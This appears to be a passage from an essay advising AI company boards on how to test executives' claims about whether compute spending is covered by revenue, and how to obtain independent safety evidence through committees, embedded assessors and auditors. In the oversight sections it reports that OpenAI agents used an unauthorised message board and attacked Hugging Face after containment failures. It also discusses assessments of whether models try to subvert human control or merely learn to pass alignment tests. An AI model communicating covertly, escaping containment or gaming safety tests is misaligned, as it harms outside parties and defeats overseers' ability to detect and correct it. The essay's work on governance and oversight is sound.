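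An economist can estimate what share of the possible harm the company would bear. The estimate will always be rough, but directors don't need much precision. In the shared-harm example, the company would choose two months of testing whether it bore 25% or 40% of the harm, and four months would still be best for society.

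## The claim that revenue will cover the computing power being bought

An AI company has to buy computing power before it knows what it will be able to sell. In February 2026 Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. The contracts then run for years, and the company has to pay for them with revenue from models that have not been trained yet.

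An executive who tells the board that revenue will cover the company's computing power is forecasting both what the company will owe and what it will earn. Directors should test the two forecasts together because one event can upset both. If a data centre opens a year late, the company can serve fewer customers and earns less. If a new model disappoints, the company earns less but owes the same. OpenAI's sales were roughly flat in October and November 2026, and a Wall Street Journal report partly blamed the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

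### How a shortfall can rush a release

Suppose a company has $12 billion in cash and has promised its lenders to keep at least $8 billion. It earns $4 billion a month and spends $5 billion, mostly on computing power it has already agreed to buy. Its next model is due in a month and should add $1.5 billion a month in revenue. If the model launches on time, the company's cash falls to $11 billion and then starts to recover. If testers need three more months, its cash falls to $8 billion, and any further delay would break the loan terms.

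A company with $60 billion in cash would lose the same $4.5 billion in sales from a three-month delay, but it could afford to wait. Directors who approve a large contract for computing power are therefore also deciding how long they will be able to hold back a later model. If testers then ask for three more months, the finance chief may be right that the company can't afford the delay.

Amodei describes AI companies as dividing their computing power between serving customers and research. If demand is lower than expected, more of it goes to research, so the company loses money but trains stronger models. The company could then have a more urgent need to sell a model that may require more testing because it is more capable.

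This last step is an inference. It is hard to find a documented case of an AI company releasing a model early because of a revenue shortfall, and a company short of money can also sell shares, borrow or rent out spare capacity. But all three get harder once investors know it is short of money.

### What the company actually has to pay

Headline totals for spending on computing power often combine amounts a company must pay, amounts it can still avoid and amounts that have only been announced, so a board needs a separate figure for each.

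In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). That comes to about $45 billion in total. But either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. This also puts Anthropic's supply at risk, because SpaceX might want the chips back for xAI just when Anthropic needs them most.

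Most of Anthropic's other contracts are much harder to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the company's cloud commitments at $475 billion or more and notes that it owes much of this even if its customers use very little.

Some agreements set a maximum capacity. In August 2026 OpenAI arranged for "up to" roughly 8 gigawatts from a complex in Pike County, Ohio, with the first 800 megawatts expected by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Directors would have to read the contract to learn how much of the remaining 90% OpenAI must take.

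Announced funding can shrink as well. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but bought a $30 billion stake instead (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). A board that had counted on the full amount to pay for chips would have been $70 billion short.

Anthropic's total commitments, including leases, are about $895.4 billion, according to its amended prospectus of November 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). About $213.8 billion of this comes with termination rights or with conditions that must be met before the arrangement starts, according to the investors' newsletter AdValorem (*Anthropic’s Amended S-1*, 2026). Not all of that $213.8 billion is optional spending for Anthropic. Some of the conditions concern whether suppliers can find the financing or the buildings,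 and the danger in those cases is that the capacity never arrives.

A contract's total value also doesn't show when the money is due. OpenAI has a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* also lists an eight-year, $138 billion contract with Amazon and a $250 billion commitment to Microsoft with no published schedule. Together these come to $688 billion, but the board can't compare that with a 2030 revenue forecast without knowing how much is due by then. For each contract, the board should ask for the payment due each year, the earliest date the company can leave and the cost of leaving.

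### What a run rate leaves out

AI companies usually describe their sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. Suppose a company's monthly revenue rises evenly from $2 billion in January to $4.2 billion in December. Its December run rate is 12 times $4.2 billion, or about $50 billion. But its monthly revenue averaged $3.1 billion, so its revenue for the year was about $37 billion.

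These figures are illustrative, but OpenAI's are similar. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, while it expects to earn about $35 billion in the year.

For a fast-growing company, a run rate is a better guide to next month's sales than last year's total. But it can mislead directors who compare it with a year's bills or don't know how the company calculated it. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines the money from its active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. If customers try a new model heavily for a few weeks, this method could treat that level of use as if it would last all year.

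In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was close to $50 billion, roughly $20 billion below figures in earlier media reports. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the difference to calculation method rather than a fall in sales. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate.

Directors can compare a run rate with the accounts. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $40 billion a year. Landymore reports that revenue grew 50% from the second quarter to the third. If monthly revenue grew steadily at that rate, September's would have been about $3.8 billion, or roughly $45 billion a year. Growth within the quarter would account for about half of the difference between $40 billion and the $50 billion run rate. The finance team should be able to explain the rest.

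### The coverage calculation

A board can test coverage with one formula. Suppose a company plans to spend $600 billion on computing power over five years, can devote 60% of its revenue to it, and earns $37 billion in the first year. If revenue is multiplied by *x* each year, it covers the plan when

0.6 × $37 billion × (1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + *x*⁴) = $600 billion.

Solving this gives an *x* of about 1.91, so revenue has to grow by about 91% a year. Using the $50 billion run rate as the first year's revenue lowers the required growth to about 73%.

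| Illustrative case | First year's revenue | Annual growth | Fifth year's revenue | Available for computing power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that covers the plan | $37bn | 91.4% | $497bn | $600bn | None |
| Run rate mistaken for the year's revenue | $50bn | 73.4% | $452bn | $600bn | None |
| What that growth really provides | $37bn | 73.4% | $335bn | $444bn | $156bn |
| Slower growth | $37bn | 60% | $242bn | $351bn | $249bn |

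Confusing the two kinds of revenue would therefore leave this company $156 billion short even if it grew at the rate management promised. If it grew 60%, which would be extraordinary for almost any other business of this size, the gap would be about $250 billion before outside funding.

The 60% share is a reasonable assumption. AdValorem reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 57% of its revenue in the period. A company that also has to pay staff, taxes and interest could not spend a much larger share on compute for long without outside funding.

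A company can run out of cash partway through a five-year plan even if total revenue covers total bills. In the 91% case, if the company pays $120 billion every year, its cumulative shortfall peaks at $214 billion at the end of the third year. If payments instead rise from $40 billion to $200 billion in equal steps, the shortfall peaks a year later, at about $98 billion. Directors should ask for this peak figure as well as the five-year total, because investors and lenders have to provide that amount.

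Fast-growing companies often spend more than they earn, and investors may be glad to pay the difference, so a gap between revenue and computing costs doesn't prove that the plan is reckless. But when there is a gap, an executive who says revenue will cover the cost should say instead that revenue and new investors will cover it.

### OpenAI's forecasts and results

OpenAI's figure for its own plan has changed several times.

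| When | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments over about eight years |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing power by 2030 |
| Reported in July 2026 | $750 billion | Computing power by 2030 |
| July 2026 presentation, reported in September | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The shorter period explains part of the fall from $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the July increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge in the competition for computing power. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) cautions that this figure may include infrastructure that the February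 figure left out.

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue target for the first quarter. OpenAI had also missed its goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and had 900 million by February. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, had raised concerns internally about whether the company could pay for its future contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Directors had been questioning Sam Altman's strategy of committing to more and more computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*.

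OpenAI called the report "prime clickbait". Altman and Friar said in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned". They may have been, but two executives who disagreed and wanted to calm investors would probably have signed the same statement. Directors could have learned more by asking Friar, without Altman in the room, how fast revenue had to grow to pay for the contracts and how likely she thought that growth was.

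Projected spending rose 25% within three months. The increase may have been justified, since sales grew quickly over the summer, but a director who had asked questions in April should have wanted to know which answer had changed.

Enough results are now available to score some of management's forecasts.

| Forecast or target | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | 900 million in February 2026 | At least 10% too high |
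| Revenue of $30 billion in 2026 | About $35 billion, by the latest forecast | About 14% too low |
| Cash burn of $25 billion in 2026 | $45 billion, by the latest forecast | Costs beyond revenue 80% higher than planned |
| Run rate at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | About 20% below internal expectations |

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash coming in. OpenAI will probably beat the 2026 revenue target it had in April but burn $20 billion more than it planned. A board that focused on revenue would have missed this larger error. The latest figures come from unnamed sources, and the year isn't over, so the directors should repeat the comparison with the company's own accounts.

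OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. A source told Fortune that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last more than three years at that pace if all of it is available. If OpenAI again burns 80% more than it forecast, it will burn $72 billion that year, and at that pace the money would last less than two years.

The revenue forecast for 2027 is about $105 billion, triple the figure for 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5 times in 2025, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion. It grew about 2.7 times in 2026, so tripling in 2027 would require growth to speed up, starting from two flat months. That could happen, since OpenAI says its business run rate doubled in the third quarter and advertising is growing rapidly.

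The board can check this forecast before the end of 2027. If monthly revenue starts from the current $4.2 billion, it has to grow about 11% every month to reach $105 billion for the year. At that rate, the annual run rate would be about $68 billion by the end of March. If it is still $50 billion, revenue will have to grow even faster later in the year, and directors can ask management where that growth will come from.

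The July presentation shows how much the longer plan relies on outside money. It forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. At a constant growth rate of about 77% a year, revenue would total roughly $760 billion over the five years, less than the $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure alone. OpenAI nevertheless expected to burn only $278 billion because, as Stan explains, partners would finance much of the construction. OpenAI's directors should ask what the partners get in return and what happens if they stop building.

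### What Anthropic's chief executive feared

Amodei told Patel why an AI company can't safely buy as much computing power as it hopes to need. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, he said, and its run rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the run rate would reach $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. But if revenue came to $800 billion instead, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen if the growth came a year late.

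Amodei therefore chose to buy less computing power and accept that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He also complained that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) adds that he relied on Anthropic's focus on business customers, whom he considers less fickle than consumers.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. The company had bought too little computing power and had to obtain another $5 billion of it under short-term commitments at much higher prices. Mainly for that reason, it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating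 profit.

Anthropic lost some profit and probably some customers by buying too little computing power, but Amodei thought buying too much could destroy the company. When overbuying is so much more dangerous than underbuying, a sensible company will buy somewhat less than its best forecast of demand calls for.

Anthropic has since made much larger commitments. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of spending on US infrastructure, and a year later its signed commitments totaled nearly $900 billion. It expects to incur nearly half of that by the end of 2030. About $70 billion is due by September 2027, which leaves an average of more than $110 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

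The coverage test applies here too. If 60% of revenue goes to computing power, Anthropic needs about $117 billion of revenue to pay the first year's $70 billion. Its third-quarter pace was $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to average about 70% more than that. Later it would need more than $180 billion a year. Neither figure is absurd given how fast revenue has grown, but growth is slowing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% the quarter before.

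Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale. That would pay the first year's bill twice. A shortage of cash is therefore unlikely to force it to rush a release in 2027, but the risk is greater towards 2030.

Anthropic's position looks safer than OpenAI's, but their published totals measure different things. Anthropic's total covers only the contracts it has signed, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more. OpenAI's $856 billion is its total planned spending over five years, some of which may not yet be under contract.

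### When the sceptics were wrong

A director who dismissed tenfold growth at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong about Anthropic. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most forecasters had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were among the furthest off. AI experts were also too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

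Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. The dispute over OpenAI's method makes such counts uncertain. The forecast was still too low, because OpenAI's lower September figure of nearly $50 billion plus four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is almost $118 billion.

Directors therefore shouldn't assume that a cautious forecast is accurate. If they had cut every executive forecast in half, they would have ordered far too little computing power and lost customers. Todd's results suggest cutting forecasts by less than that.

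But the results cover one period of very rapid growth, when the same surprise made many forecasts too low at once. They don't show that company leaders will be nearly right in a slowdown. A slightly too optimistic forecast can also do serious damage when a company has signed contracts based on it, as in Amodei's example of $800 billion instead of $1 trillion. The board should keep scoring its executives' forecasts of revenue, costs and delivery dates separately, because OpenAI's record for 2026 would look good on one and poor on another.

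### Testing the next contract

Before it approves another large contract, a board should see what happens if management is wrong. The downside case should be bad enough to need a plan, such as 60% growth when management expects 91%. It should also list events that would trigger a response, because executives already in trouble tend to wait another quarter. The triggers might look like this.

| Trigger | Response agreed beforehand |
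|---|---|
| Run rate is 15% below plan for two months | No new contracts until the board reviews the forecast |
| Cash would cover less than 18 months of the downside case | Raise money, cancel what the company can cancel, or rent out capacity |
| A data centre is more than six months late | Recalculate both revenue and payments |
| A customer providing over 5% of revenue gives notice | Repeat the coverage test without that customer |

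The board should also rule out shortening safety tests as a response to any of these. That promise is easier to keep if the company has the money to wait. The company in the earlier example, with $12 billion in cash, could afford a delay of only three months, and would need $15 billion to afford six. Before signing, directors can ask how late the next model could be before the company missed a payment, and require a larger reserve if a serious safety delay could last longer than that.

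#### Projects that looked similar

Management's forecast starts from the company's own plans, so directors should also look at how similar projects turned out. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid vast amounts of optical fibre, and many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown more than twelvefold a year, but it was only roughly doubling each year. The internet did eventually need the fibre, but several of the companies that laid it went bankrupt first.

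Nvidia's revenue, by contrast, rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in two financial years, faster than the 91% a year in the coverage example. To prevent management from choosing only successes like Nvidia, or a sceptic from choosing only bankruptcies, a board should agree on which projects count as similar before anyone looks up the results. It should ask how late those projects were as well as how much they earned.

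#### Who the customers are

Much of an AI company's revenue can disappear quickly. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue. That is about 15% of what Anthropic has to pay for computing power and other commitments in the year after September, and a little over 1% of its total commitments. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for minimum payments.

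Anthropic has disclosed that about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months. Directors can't tell from this how much the company depends on its largest few customers. They should ask what share of revenue comes from the top ten and what those customers would do if a rival offered the same quality for less. In the coverage example, losing 10% of each year's revenue would open a $60 billion gap.

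A board should assess revenue from a supplier that is also an investor separately from other revenue. PitchBook (2026) described Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue. Google is also a major supplier, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on its cloud services. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, both of which also supply OpenAI with computing power.

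It can be sound for a chip supplier to own part of an AI company, because the supplier then has a reason to deliver on time and may renegotiate rather than let the company fail. But if the supplier buys the company's services partly because the company buys its chips, both purchases may stop together. The board should see the revenue forecast without the supplier's purchases.

Suppliers and investors may also run short of money at the same time as the company. After the April report about OpenAI's missed targets, Oracle's shares fell 7.7%, and shares in SoftBank, which had committed $60 billion to OpenAI, fell almost 10%. A downside case is therefore too optimistic if it assumes these partners will provide more money when OpenAI's sales weaken.

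#### What happens when prices fall

AI companies keep cutting prices, which makes revenue forecasts easy to misread. If the price of a unit of AI use halves every year, usage must multiply by about 3.8 each year for revenue to grow by 91%. Usage may therefore soar while revenue still doesn't cover the company's costs. Anthropic said price cuts and discounts made its revenue increase between the second and third quarters about $600 million, or about a tenth, smaller than it would otherwise have been.

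Cheaper chips and better software lower the cost of serving each customer, so profits don't have to fall when prices do. But a long contract can fix what a company pays for capacity while its selling prices keep dropping. A rival that signs two years later may pay less for the same computing power and charge less for its models. Management should use the same assumption about technical progress throughout the forecast. If it assumes that cheaper computing will bring in many more customers, it should also assume that competitors will get cheaper computing.

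### The expertise the board needs

The board should include someone who has managed a company's cash through a bad year. That person will know to ask about the peak shortfall, the loan terms and the difference between a run rate and revenue earned. OpenAI's two bank chief executives, Vélez and Vince, are probably well equipped to ask these questions. If a bank will earn fees from arranging the loan, the board should not rely on that bank's opinion of whether the company can repay it.

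Reviewing infrastructure contracts requires a different background. Companies that buy gas, electricity or network capacity often sign "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay whether or not they use what they ordered. A lawyer or executive who has negotiated these can find the last date the company can leave and work out who pays if a supplier is late. An engineer should visit the site, because a data centre with no connection to the power grid won't open by the date in the contract.

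The hardest skill to find is knowing how computing power turns into better models, and better models into sales. Amodei argues that research spending has diminishing returns. In his example, raising the research share of a $100 billion computing budget from 50% to 70% costs another $20 billion but improves the model only a little, so the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel objects that even a small advantage could be very valuable if it sped up further research. Directors need a researcher who can estimate how much the extra spending would improve the model.

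Besides a researcher, the board needs someone who knows what customers will pay for, because a better model doesn't always sell. One early tester of GPT-6.2 praised its ability to operate a computer but still preferred a rival's model for coding. The researcher and the sales expert should each write down their forecasts before comparing them. If the researcher expects the next model to be only slightly better and the sales expert expects revenue to triple, the board should resolve that disagreement before it signs the contract for computing power.

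## Where a board can get evidence that management did not prepare

A board that wants to test any of the five claims needs evidence from people whom management does not control. They might be directors on a safety committee, outside researchers working in the company's offices, internal auditors, an auditing firm or the company's own staff. Companies tend to call most of these independent, which tells a board very little. Four questions are more useful:

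- Who chooses the assessor?
- Who sets the scope?
- Who can edit the findings?
- Who receives them first?

An executive who chooses the assessor can pick a lenient one. If executives set the scope, they can keep even a strict assessor away from the weak point, and the report will be accurate but useless. If they edit the report, they can remove bad news, and if they read the findings first, they have time to fix the problem or prepare an explanation before the directors learn of it.

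These arrangements can change what assessors report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories have to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories.

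### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC has unusually strong powers for a safety committee. It can require safeguards and halt releases, and it has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped a release. Six months later he testified at the Musk trial about the delays described earlier, some formally requested and others caused by requests for more data. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or what worried the committee.

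Executives do not choose the SSC's members, and the committee reaches its own conclusions. Its scope is less clear because OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that defines its authority. Its main weakness is that its evidence comes largely from briefings by company leadership. As an observer on the PBC's board, Kolter can also see the information its directors get about safety decisions, but management prepares much of that too.

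Asking for more data partly makes up for this. A member can refuse to finish the review until a missing result arrives, but only if they notice it is missing. OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board on May 12, 2026, and the staff who noticed it did not understand its significance. After the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Management could not have briefed the committee on something it had not recognised. It could have reported the earlier containment failures, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether it did. OpenAI has since said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the attack.

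#### Staff and overlapping boards

To find problems like these, the committee would need people who can read the company's logs, and there is no public evidence that it has any. In September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive, according to Not For Private Gain. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation had no staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation can oversee the company without doing research, but part-time directors can't investigate much by themselves.

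If the people the PBC has promised to provide remain its employees, management still chooses the assessors and controls their careers. The committee would do better to hire an evaluation researcher and a security engineer itself, and give them permanent access to incident records.

Overlap between the two boards has some value because the directors know the business and hear about plans early. But a director who approves a launch budget at the PBC may later have to decide, as a member of the SSC, whether the same launch is safe. Under OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general, directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training.

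#### Changes since September

The agreements also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano's appointment meets that requirement. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, so he can judge an evaluation without much help. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is keeping his government post but will take no part there in model evaluations or in anything involving OpenAI.

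Christiano has also joined the SSC. When O'Brien described it in 2025, the committee had four members, and all except Kolter sat on both boards. If nobody has left, three of its five members still sit on both boards.

The other change concerns evidence. Under an agreement announced in November, one group of outside assessors will send its complete findings to the SSC.

### Assessors who work inside the company

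An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded assessors, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic did have a veto over METR's earlier review of its risk report, and that it can still require some redactions.

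METR had already been working at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

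METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason was that some of the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep it from the public, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's directors, who can normally see the company's trade secrets. Directors who read only the published version would miss most of the key evidence.

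#### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
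| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are | Six weeks, with no published results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, and also publishes findings |

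Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

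Apollo accepted restrictions on what it can learn from staff and what it can publish. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

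In return, the assessors obtained the right to explain the limits of their work publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Directors should read a report's account of these limits first, because an executive who summarises the findings is likely to leave it out.

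One claim Apollo set out to assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If Apollo finds nothing wrong in that part, an executive could truthfully tell the board that outside experts looked for signs of subversion and found none. But the directors would have learned very little about the rest of that model's training, and nothing about other models.

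#### When directors see the findings

In its principles for outside assessments, OpenAI says it wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but the board should not have to wait. If an assessor finds on March 1 that agents can escape their test environment, the directors should know that week, even if the public learns of it in May.

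Transluce has published the clearest terms for reporting to directors. The SSC will receive its complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. A board negotiating with any other assessor could ask for the same terms. It could also ask to receive the draft at the same time as management, so that it can compare the draft with the final version.

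### Auditors on the company's payroll

Embedded assessors come for a few weeks or months, usually to study one subject. An internal audit function is a permanent team of employees that checks and reports to the board on how well the company manages its risks. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one, though these teams mostly deal with financial controls.

Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, proposed extending internal audit to the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that an internal audit team would give directors a more accurate view of the risks and give whistleblowers somewhere to go. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company must make somebody, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that its risk management works.

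The arrangement does well on the four questions if the board sets it up properly. A committee of directors, rather than the chief executive, should appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. The committee should also approve the year's audit plan, which should leave time for unexpected problems. Managers should see a draft and correct errors of fact, but any disagreement should go into a written reply instead of the findings. The full report then goes to the committee with a date for fixing each fault, and the auditors return after that date to check that the fault has been fixed.

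Internal auditors are well placed to carry out the year-long audit of safety decisions described earlier, and to keep checking safeguards between audits. Because they are employees, the company does not have to share its secrets with outsiders.

Schuett noted that an audit team costs money and slows people down, that its value depends heavily on who is in it, and that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits he described. Wells Fargo had a large audit department throughout its scandal over unauthorised accounts. In 2020 the US bank regulator brought charges against the bank's former chief auditor, alleging that he had failed to detect and escalate the misconduct. Auditors who hold shares in an AI company have a further reason to hesitate to report problems, since an embarrassing finding may reduce the value of their shares.

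OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that the PBC would have an Audit & Risk committee of independent directors, and such a team would naturally report to that committee. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

Later work has concentrated on outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A director can use this scale to judge how much a reassuring report depends on the company's honesty. A six-week pilot in which the company approves each request for access probably belongs near the bottom.

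### The auditors promised to the White House

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies must also form internal safety teams by then.

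Little is known about what the auditors will do. Anthropic says the companies promised to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor normally checks whether a company met a standard. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due, so the first audit reports may describe what each company does without judging whether it is enough.

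Even with standards, auditors will be able to check only part of what a board wants to know. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught a model how to pass them. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests and kept its monitors on, but not that a model that passed the tests is safe.

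The companies may also count existing arrangements toward their commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so Anthropic's directors should ask how much it earns from that work.

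A board about to hire an auditor under the Accord can settle the four questions in the contract. A committee of directors should sign the contract, agree on the scope and receive the full report. If management has already signed, the committee can at least require a private meeting with the auditor before the report is final.

### What staff can tell directors

People inside the company often know about a problem long before an assessor finds it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets recommended against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the recommendation.

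A board can prevent this kind of loss by recording dissent. Each release request should include a page where the testers give the best reason not to proceed, and no manager should be able to edit it. If nobody objects, the page should name the people who had the chance to object. OpenAI's hands-on testers could have used such a page before the April 2025 GPT-4o update to report that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

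At every regular meeting, directors should also meet with the heads of safety and security without other executives present. Asking them "What did you ask for and not get?" will usually produce a more useful answer than "Are you comfortable with this release?", because the first question is about something that happened.

A board's chance of hearing about a problem depends on who chooses the staff its directors meet. Suppose five of a company's 60 safety employees know that a required test never took place. A director who talks to ten employees chosen at random has a 61% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If each of the five has only a 50% chance of speaking up, the director's chance of hearing about the missed test is about 36%. If management picks the ten and leaves those five out, the chance is zero.

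#### Departures and protected reports

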